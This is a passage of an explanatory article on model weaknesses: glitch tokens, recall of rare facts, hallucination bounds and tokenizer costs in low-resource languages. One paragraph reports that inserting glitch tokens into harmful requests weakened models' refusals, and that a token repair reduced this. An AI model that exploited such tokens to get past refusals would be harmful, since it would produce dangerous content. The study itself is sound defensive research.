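| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |

Models from 2025 still had trouble adding long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell as the numbers grew. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

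Language models are also getting better at arithmetic on their own. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy without visible reasoning. It reached 100 percent when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, which contains no information about the problem but gives the model more positions to compute with. Extra tokens had not helped GPT-3.5.

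### Tokens that the model hardly ever saw

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the embeddings of the tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. They looked for the token closest to the centre of each group and kept finding the same odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", each with a leading space. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it returned "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second. A GPT-3 model answered a similar request with "You're a jerk."

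They then had that GPT-3 model repeat all 50,257 tokens, one at a time, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand suspicious ones in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website".

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary was built from different text than the model was trained on. A string can get its own token by occurring very often on just a few web pages. If the developer leaves those pages out of the training data, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model is never trained on it. Many of the strings looked like leftovers from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads.

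*glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked this against a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. "EStreamFrame", from a software library for the game platform Steam, occurred in none of the 20,610 files, and "UCHIJ", from Minecraft crash logs, occurred in five. Other rare tokens are by-products of byte-pair encoding, such as " practition", which the tokenizer creates as a step towards " practitioner" and which then appears almost only in misspellings and broken lines. Rarity doesn't explain every case, since the token ".[" behaved oddly despite occurring in 20,604 of the files. The post suggests that a model may also learn to pay little attention to tokens that are little help in predicting what follows.

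The way training works explains why a model can't handle a token it never saw. Every embedding starts out as a list of small random values. After each batch of text, training changes it as follows:

new embedding = old embedding − step size × slope of the loss

The slope measures how the loss would change if the embedding changed slightly. If a token does not occur in the batch, its embedding has no effect on the predictions, so the slope is zero and the embedding stays where it was. It can still move a little because many developers shrink all weights slightly at every step, and some models use the same values to read tokens and to predict them.

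*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of each embedding in current models (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Qwen3.8-27B has 243 empty rows that only pad its vocabulary to a convenient size. These had a typical length of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In all four models studied, 13 of the 256 single-byte tokens were still at their starting values, and they were exactly the 13 whose bytes can never occur in valid text under the standard encoding, UTF-8.

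### Finding and repairing them

Land and Bartolo turned this into a general detection method in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They searched the embeddings for tokens that still looked untrained, then asked the model to repeat them to check which ones caused errors. Researchers have since applied their software to other models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44 percent of the under-trained tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them. In two coding models with larger vocabularies, most were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. In *GlitchMiner* (2026), Wu and colleagues instead searched for the tokens that make a model's prediction of the next token most uncertain, which worked better than earlier methods on ten models.

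The largest recent counts use a much broader definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token of ten openly available models and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. By this standard, 12 to 20 percent of each vocabulary was faulty. Two of the three tasks depend on knowing a token's letters, so these figures also include failures from the letter problem and greatly overestimate the number of unused tokens. They are still useful for comparing models that share a vocabulary. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights failed on 22,026 tokens and the version with 70 billion on 15,878, so a better model can handle some tokens that a weaker one can't.

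Tang and colleagues also developed a repair that leaves the model unchanged. For each faulty token, they searched for other tokens that spell the same string and that the model handles well. A small program replaces the faulty token with those tokens whenever it appears in a prompt. This fixed 85 percent of the faulty tokens without affecting the normal ones. Building the list of replacements took at most about two hours on eight graphics processors. On a sample of the faulty tokens in five of the models, accuracy at copying text exactly rose from 39.5 to 65.7 percent. Because the repair changes only the tokens, not the model or the text, the improvement is direct evidence that the tokens cause many of the failures.

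The repair also made the models safer. When the researchers inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of the requests before the repair and 6.1 percent after it. The hole had made the models more dangerous by interfering with their ability to refuse.

Tang and colleagues cite cases of glitch tokens in the newest models (GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5), but the Opus case probably has another cause. The prompt in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* consists of ordinary words, "see the below", followed by a dash. The post suggests that the model treated this as an unfinished prompt and continued it.

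Developers can prevent unused tokens before training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the training of a model with 120 billion weights, reports that a large group of the model's 131,072 tokens never occurred in the training data. This group included tokens reserved for the native digits of several Indian scripts. The developers fixed the gaps by changing the data, and they recommend counting how often each token occurs before training.

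### What a new vocabulary changes

By February 14, 2023, ChatGPT no longer showed the strange behaviour, but Rumbelow and Watkins could still get it from a GPT-3 model. Changing the vocabulary removes the problem more thoroughly. GPT-2's vocabulary had separate tokens for long runs of two garbled characters, which the LessWrong catalogue traces to a few old comments on archive.org. The tokenizers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain none of these tokens. A tokenizer without a token for a string splits it into shorter pieces, which the model has usually seen many times. Similarly, a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits can't produce the misaligned groups behind GPT-3.5's errors in the fourth digit.

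A developer who changes the vocabulary to save computation or cover more languages may close both holes without knowing about either. The new vocabulary can have unused tokens too, but they will be different strings. Anyone relying on a model's inability to read a particular string would have to retest the model on that string after every such change.

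## Recalling facts that are rare in the training data

A token that never occurs in the training data is an extreme case. More often, a model has read about something only a few times. A small number of people, places and events take up much of the web, while a huge number of others appear on only a handful of pages each. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the research on this long tail. Its examples include rare diseases, the procedural rules of lower courts, holidays in countries with little presence online, and rare languages. Models often give fluent but wrong answers to questions about such things, which makes the gaps in their knowledge hard to notice.

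### Counting the documents behind an answer

The best-known measurement of this hole comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). Kandpal, Deng and colleagues worked mainly with two families of models whose training text is public, BLOOM (up to 176 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion). For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The software took about three weeks to recognize the names in 2.1 terabytes of text.

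The largest BLOOM model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did. A straight line through these two points gives

accuracy in percent ≈ 15 + 10 × log₁₀(number of documents)

Each tenfold increase in documents adds about ten percentage points of accuracy. Going from 10 documents to 100 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes a hundred times as many new documents. The exact numbers come from one model and one set of questions, but the other models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern.

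The counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Still, it matters whether the subject and answer appear in the same document. Among facts with fewer than five documents mentioning both, the number of pages that mention only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted accuracy.

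Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are harder by testing people on one of the two sets, with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so the rare questions are not harder to understand, though people answering from memory would presumably have struggled with them too.

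A more direct test was to change the training data. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that mentioned both names, which removed about 30 percent of the text, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents. Its shorter training also made it slightly worse overall, but the large drop on these questions is good evidence that the knowledge comes from the documents. (Some developers now delete documents to create a deliberate limit.) Both models did badly on questions with few documents, so the experiment doesn't measure how much one extra page helps with a rare fact.

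Kandpal and colleagues argue that collecting more web text would not help much, because different collections mostly cover the same popular facts. The document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. Larger models did better. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained specifically for such questions. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, which is a thousand times smaller but still nearly 6,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. Extrapolating this far gives a poor forecast, and it assumes that developers change nothing except the model's size.

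### How common material crowds out rare material

The logarithm describes how recall depends on rarity, and Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for that dependence by ranking features by utility (frequency times strength). In the earlier example, one task makes up 95 percent of the data and another 5 percent, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's first three features rank fifth, tenth and sixteenth overall. The table shows what models of different capacities would keep. The last two columns give the strength of the missing features as a percentage of the task's total.

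| Room for features | Kept from common task | Kept from rare task | Common task missing | Rare task missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7.1 | 24.0 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 4.5 | 17.3 |

The rare task gains a lot from the fifth place and less from later ones. A birthday that appears on three web pages makes up far less than 5 percent of the data, so it would be very low in such a ranking.

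The ranking describes only the end result of training. During training, a small model repeatedly learns the rare task and loses it again. A batch of text that contains a rare example moves the weights towards representing it. The next batches contain only common material, which a small model still has a lot to learn about, so they produce strong updates that overwrite the change. The model then has to start over when the next rare example arrives. A larger model has already learned most of the common material, so these batches produce weaker updates, some of the change survives, and the next rare example can build on it.

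Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Small models learned the task after each batch and forgot it before the next one, while larger models accumulated what they had learned.

They then looked for the same effect in real language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights, which they trained with the openly documented OLMo software on up to 210 billion tokens. For the new tasks, they picked 100 arbitrary tokens. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add two tokens, with sums that wrap around as on a clock. They kept half of each task's 10,000 examples for testing, so a model that only memorized its training examples would fail. The task examples appeared in training at frequencies from about a thousand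 per batch to one every ten batches.

The larger models learned the comparison task from less frequent examples than the smaller ones needed. On the addition task, only larger models that saw it fairly often learned to handle new pairs. Adding 100 examples at once every 100 batches also produced worse results than adding one to every batch, although the total was the same.

The researchers also measured whether training on ordinary text pushed the weights in the direction that mattered for the comparison task. In the model with 20 million weights, it often did so by chance. The similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with 1 billion weights, the similarity was almost exactly zero, so training on ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

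Unlike a birthday, these tasks are patterns that a model can work out from many examples. But a model also has to retain a fact from one mention to the next, and a fact that appears on ten web pages will usually have very long gaps between mentions.

### Predicting recall, and a possible ceiling

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, tried to predict from the training data which facts a model will recall. They argue that the number of joint mentions isn't enough, because a fact is harder to learn when its subject also appears in many other contexts. For example, the location of NVIDIA's headquarters should be easier to remember than that of Apple's, since "Apple" turns up in all kinds of text. For a subject s and an answer o, they calculate

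I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log₂[P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

where P(s, o) is the share of documents that mention both and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that mention each. Take a million documents, 100 of which mention both names. If each name appears in 1,000 documents, the fraction in the brackets is 100, its logarithm is 6.6, and I is 0.00066. If the subject appears in 10,000 documents instead, the fraction is 10 and I drops to 0.00033. The number of joint mentions is the same, but the score is half as large.

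The researchers take the logarithm of I and rescale it to a value between 0 and 1, which they call MI. They then add the model's size, with Φ for the number of weights:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

They compared this score with the accuracy of 24 models, from 14 million to 176 billion weights, on 12,671 facts of 15 kinds, such as birthplaces and headquarters. For each fact, the models completed 20 differently worded sentences 20 times each. In GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, joint mentions alone explained 59 percent of the variation in accuracy. Adding specificity raised this to 84 percent, and adding size made almost no difference.

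The formula makes the effect of size small. A fact with an MI of 0.5 scores 0.489 for a model with 1 billion weights and 0.491 for one with 176 billion. Jiang and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each model, so the good fit mostly reflects frequency and specificity. They averaged the accuracy over groups of facts with similar scores, which removes a lot of noise. For single questions, the prediction for GPT-NeoX was typically off by about 27 percentage points. The score therefore predicts a model's accuracy on a type of fact much better than it predicts whether the model knows a particular fact.

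Even on facts with the highest possible score, accuracy was only about 53 percent for the largest BLOOM model, 58 percent for GPT-NeoX and 63 percent for a 13-billion-weight model that the researchers trained themselves. Average accuracy across all facts stayed below 20 percent even at 176 billion weights, and it improved more and more slowly as models got larger. Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence of an upper limit on how many facts a model can retain from pretraining alone.

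This is compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues that larger models learn what smaller ones can't, unless the ceiling is a hard limit. Both studies find diminishing returns to size. In the scaling law that Huang and colleagues start from, the part of the loss due to limited size falls as Φ^(−0.46), where Φ is the number of weights. Each tenfold increase in weights therefore leaves about 35 percent of that loss, and helps less than the one before. A hard limit would conflict with the utility ranking, in which a large enough model learns every feature.

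The evidence for a hard limit is weak. It concerns the facts with the highest scores, so rarity can't explain the apparent limit. Part of the limit may come from the test. One of the test sentences was "[name] was born in", which a model can complete with a year even if it knows the city, and the test counted an answer as correct only if the expected name appeared. The models are also old, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues in the largest current ones.

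### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never read a person's birthday can only guess it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

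Their proof rests on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false, drawn at random. Any language model can act as a judge of these statements if we accept those to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| for the number of true ones, the proof shows that

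model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the source.

For example, take 1,000 people who come up equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones. Suppose the model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its guesses for the other 200 people evenly over the year. As a judge, it accepts the 800 true statements it has learned and rejects everything else, including 200 true ones. True statements make up half the mixture, so its error rate is half of 20 percent, or 10 percent. It accepts statements that make up 80 percent of both its own output and the source, so δ is zero. The formula then gives

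2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model guesses one unknown birthday in 365 correctly, so its real error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199, which is almost equal to the bound.

Nobody knows how many birthdays are missing from the training text, but a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from work by Alan Turing provides an estimate based on the birthdays that appear only once. If 2,000 of 10,000 birthday mentions are of birthdays that appear nowhere else in the text, then about 20 percent of new mentions from the same source should be of birthdays that the text doesn't contain. The model may well have memorized every birthday it saw once, but those birthdays still indicate how many others it never saw.

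*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues later built on, shows where the argument applies. It considers posts about who did what, when, where and why. If half of these facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of what it produces about them. But the argument gives no reason why a model must invent article titles, since few titles are likely to be missing from that data.

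The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the facts are arbitrary, and that the model is well calibrated. Error-free data are unrealistic, but assuming them makes the bound cautious, since false statements in the data would only add to the model's own errors. The facts must be arbitrary because a model could do better than guessing if, for example, a person's name helped predict the date. Pretraining encourages calibration, but post-training can change it. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because most tests give no points for answering "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

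A model that learns to decline to answer no longer gives a wrong birthday, but it still doesn't know the right one. Developers can therefore remove the floor on errors without closing the hole, which would require supplying the missing fact.

### What the newest models recall

Recall without search has improved quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that covers law, health, business, software and other fields, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly at its highest setting. On earlier versions, Artificial Analysis reported a best result of 56 percent, from Gemini 3 Pro, and later 67 percent, from Claude Fable 5.1. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these numbers probably understate the progress.

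Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This implies it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 percent. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, compared with only 4 percent of the time for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model's willingness to guess can distort the measured size of the hole. A model that declines a question may still know the answer, so its low score can overstate how much it lacks. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports results from a test of 1,000 short factual questions. When the research group asked only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent. In August 2026 the group began telling models that the test was a guessing game with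 no penalty for wrong answers. Among the retested models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic likewise found that its model Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

None of these tests groups its questions by how often the facts appear in the training data, and many of the questions may be difficult for reasons other than rarity. The developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the count by Kandpal and colleagues for a current model. The high scores suggest that the estimate of 10¹⁵ required weights is too pessimistic, but they also reflect post-training and reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models they tested had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts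 in the study but needed to reason to recall some of them.

The figures that compare recall with search are about a year older. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) has one set of questions that models answer from memory and another for which they all get the same search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these results, in percent:

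| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The two columns come from different questions, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of how much search helps, and probably an underestimate. The questions answered from memory ask for single facts that are on Wikipedia, such as who played the harmonica in the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search questions often need several facts in a row, and one of them asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years. The models also differ much less with search than without it. Much of the difference between them without search may come from how often they decline to answer, but a model with poor recall can still do nearly as well as the others once it can look things up.

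### Filling the hole with search or extra training

Retrieval, which means finding relevant text and putting it into the prompt, works because it gives the model a different task. The model has to find the answer in a passage and repeat it, rather than recall a fact that came up only a few times in training. Almost every document in pretraining trains this ability, so even a fairly small model will have learned it. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the fact has very low utility, but the ability to use a passage has very high utility. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and can supply facts that are newer than the model.

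Kandpal and colleagues first gave the GPT-Neo models a 300-word extract from Wikipedia that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the models, like the people in the earlier comparison, now did better on rare facts than on common ones. The researchers then gave the models the top three passages from an ordinary search method, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. This also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, most of all for rare facts. The search was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts, so accuracy still depended somewhat on how common a fact was.

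Retrieval works only if a page contains the fact and the query leads to it. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which openly available models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases. The prompts described the patient's symptoms, but the models still had to recall which disease fit them. A search for the symptoms might turn up the right disease, but someone who already suspects it would find the right page much faster.

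Developers can also put the fact into the weights. The utility ranking places a rare task low because it makes up a small share of the data, and further training can change that share. The model with room for four features learned nothing about the rare task, but if each task made up half of the data, it would keep two features of each. The missing part of the rare task would fall from 100 to 24 percent, while the missing part of the common task would rise from 13.5 to 24 percent. A larger model with room to spare would lose less of the common task. If the developer then trained the four-feature model on the original mixture for long enough, it would lose the rare task again.

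Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model, and they cite earlier research in which post-training gave small models abilities they had not learned in pretraining. This can take very little text. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that a model stores knowledge efficiently after about 1,000 exposures. For 1,000 facts in sentences of 20 tokens, that is 20 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 210 billion tokens in the longest training runs of Huang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that varied wording matters more than repetition, so copying the same sentence 1,000 times may not be enough.

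Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new facts at first reduced the number of made-up answers and later increased it. A developer who adds rare facts this way therefore also has to check the model's other answers. If the model retrieves facts instead, the developer can correct or remove a fact by editing the page it comes from.

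## Working in languages with little training text

In a language that rarely appears on the web, nearly every fact and most words are rare in the training text. The tokenizer also splits many languages into far more pieces than English, because its tokens were chosen by frequency in mostly English text.

### How much text each language has

Developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, estimate each language's share of it:

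| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37 |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 |

Japanese has almost nine times as much text as Arabic but only a third as many speakers. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about 0.0001 percent of the text, or roughly one page for every 400,000 in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts Tamil, Urdu, Telugu, Marathi and Swahili below 0.1 percent, though each has tens of millions of speakers.

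Web text is unevenly distributed across languages even when English is excluded. In FineWeb-2, a large public collection of non-English web text, ten languages supply three quarters of the documents, according to the figures in *Apertus* (2025). Page and document counts are only a rough guide to how much text in each language a model is trained on, since pages differ in length and developers filter them.

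The available text can also be narrow. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 to state media, along with 8.3 percent of the Turkmen pages and 6.8 percent of the Khmer pages. For Chinese, the figure was 0.2 percent.

### Why tokenizers cut other scripts into more pieces

Many current tokenizers apply byte-pair encoding to bytes rather than letters. A character in the Burmese script takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter, and in a rare script the tokenizer may never join the three into one token. One word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, consists of a consonant and three marks, or twelve bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, compared with one for the English word.

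Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured this on about 2,000 sentences that human translators had put into 200 languages. They define a language's premium as

premium = tokens for the text in that language / tokens for the same text in English

GPT-4's tokenizer needed 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for the same text in English, 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian, 3.0 for Arabic, 11.7 for Burmese and 15.1 for Shan. Even Portuguese, which needed the fewest tokens after English, needed about 50 percent more. Since companies charge by the token, speakers of these languages pay more for the same request. They also wait longer and can fit less text into the context window.

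Dropping the tokenizer helps, but large differences between languages remain. A model that reads bytes directly still needs 3.5 times as many bytes for Burmese as for English, and 3.9 times as many for Shan. A tokenizer fitted to all 200 languages did better, needing 1.9 times as many tokens for Shan as for English.

Some of the difference comes from the languages themselves. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on only one of 97 languages. Some languages still needed more tokens than others for the same text. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced this gap, but making every vocabulary larger did not.

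### What newer vocabularies changed

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokenizer that doubled the vocabulary to about 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in twenty languages. The English version went from 27 tokens to 24 and the Gujarati version from 145 to 33. The Gujarati version had needed 5.4 times as many tokens as the English one, and with the new tokenizer it needed 1.4 times as many.

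A greeting is an easy case. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) covered 25 combinations of language and script from India, using the same translated sentences as Petrov and colleagues. They found a premium of 1.79 for Gujarati. The table shows some of their results for the two OpenAI tokenizers and one from the Indian company Sarvam.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
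|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The new vocabulary removed most of the premium for the larger languages, less of it for Odia, and none for Santali, which has its own script. Sarvam's tokenizer handles both Odia and Santali well, so their high premiums come mostly from OpenAI's choice of vocabulary. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support service with 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 283,601 in Odia, assuming chats have the same premium as the test sentences.

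These studies measure the length of the text, not the quality of the answers. The harm that extra tokens do to a model's ability is hard to isolate, because tokenizers also tend to have few tokens for languages with little text. Two observations suggest that scarcity matters by itself. Mizo uses Latin letters and has a low premium with every tokenizer, but a low premium doesn't give a model more Mizo to learn from. People in India often type their languages in Latin letters, which cuts the number of tokens by half or more with GPT-4's tokenizer. But Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which models did worse on these messages than on ones in the native script, even when they seemed to understand what the user wanted.

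### The same questions in many languages

To measure the gap in ability, researchers translate one set of questions into many languages. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, put 11,829 difficult exam questions into 29 languages and tested 36 models from early 2025 or earlier. They found gaps of up to 24.3 percent between languages with much text and languages with little. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, scored 79.5 percent in English and averaged 75.5 percent across languages.

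Some models scored as low as 0.6 percent in certain African languages. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10 percent. A model that scores 0.6 percent is probably failing to give usable answers, so its score can't reflect knowledge alone. Some high scores are also odd, with GPT-4o scoring 59.9 percent in English and 69.6 percent in German. Differences of a few points between two languages therefore mean little.

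More recent results come from *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense that more than 350 researchers wrote by hand and later updated with results for models from 2026. One part has 103 four-option questions, in 131 language varieties, about things like the properties of objects. Native speakers corrected every translation. The strongest systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran with reasoning on, and some averaged over 90 percent.

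The best score by any model was below 90 percent in only six languages and below 80 percent in only four. Those four, Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, are all spoken in Nigeria. In Ekpeye the best score was 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Models with downloadable weights score lower across whole regions. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, averaged 88.1 percent in European languages and 60.5 percent in those of sub-Saharan Africa.

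A question can also become harder or stop making sense in translation, which can lower a score regardless of the model's ability. At least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve", so the researchers dropped a question about sugar. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west, so they dropped two more questions in that language. These checks make it unlikely that bad questions explain a score as low as Ekpeye's.

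### Reading, writing and judging a language

A model usually understands a rare language better than it writes it. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) explains why, using translation as the example. When a model translates into English, it can work out roughly what the words mean and rely on its excellent English to write a sensible sentence. When it translates from English into the rare language, it has to write in a language it has seldom seen.

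*Global PIQA* provides some incidental evidence on writing. Two Gemini models drafted its translations, and the native speakers corrected them. Corrections averaged about 25 characters per question overall, but 274 for Ekpeye, 209 for Idoma and 132 for Urhobo. These are three of the four languages in which models were worst at answering, so models both read and write poorly in the languages with the least training text.

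Burkert and colleagues tested translation in 29 languages by having models translate English texts into each language and back. Other models then compared the result with the original. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, so that share accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages. Recall of a fact similarly rises with the logarithm of its frequency. A known weakness of the method is that a model can recover the English meaning from a clumsy translation, so the scores may overstate how well the models write in these languages.

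A model can write a language fluently and still judge its grammar poorly. For example, a model whose Finnish reads like a native speaker's can accept a word whose ending has the wrong vowels, a mistake that a Finnish child would notice. When Burkert and colleagues asked over 50 models whether sentences were grammatical, the best scored only 0.36 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. The score is low partly because linguists had picked the sentences that current models found hardest. Reasoning reliably improved translation but helped less with these judgements, and it made some models worse at them.

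### What carries over from English

A model doesn't have to learn arithmetic or the properties of glass again in each language. A 2024 study by Zhong and others, cited by Xuan and colleagues, found that models convert text in other languages into internal representations that resemble those for English. If so, a model that has learned from English pages that glass breaks can use that fact in Swahili as soon as it recognizes the Swahili words. This would explain how models can answer general questions well in languages that make up less than a thousandth of the web.

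Local knowledge doesn't transfer in this way. If people have written about a custom only in Lingala, or have never written about it, the model can't learn about it from any amount of English text. Translating the question into English wouldn't help either.

The second part of *Global PIQA* tests such knowledge. Native speakers wrote 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties, and most of the questions involve local foods, customs or traditions. These questions have only two options, so guessing scores 50 percent. If we assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, we can estimate how much it knows:

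known = (score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score) × 100

The table applies this formula to the best score in each language. All numbers are in percent.

| Language | General questions, score | General, known | Local questions, score | Local, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 93 | 76 | 52 |
| Lingala | 92 | 89 | 72 | 44 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 55 | 89 | 78 |
| Isoko | 60 | 47 | 96 | 92 |
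| Idoma | 37 | 16 | 75 | 50 |
| Ekpeye | 33 | 11 | 65 | 30 |

In Malagasy and Lingala, models handle the language well but apparently know only about half of the local answers. The drop is larger than it appears from the raw scores. The pattern is reversed in Isoko and Urhobo, but models are unlikely to know more about Isoko customs than about glass. The local questions must differ in difficulty between languages, since different people wrote each set. The results for Malagasy and Lingala are therefore consistent with the idea that local knowledge doesn't transfer, but they aren't strong evidence for it.

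Transfer can be incomplete even within a single language. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which models often failed at reasoning problems written in African American English that they solved reliably in standard English.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is spoken in Indonesian Papua and has almost no presence on the web, so a model can't have learned it in pretraining. The linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of the language in 2022. In 2023, Tanzer and others used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a model receives the grammar, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and must translate new sentences. The researchers compared the models with a person who had studied the same materials but did not speak Kalamang. Google later repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5, whose context window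 was long enough to hold the whole book.

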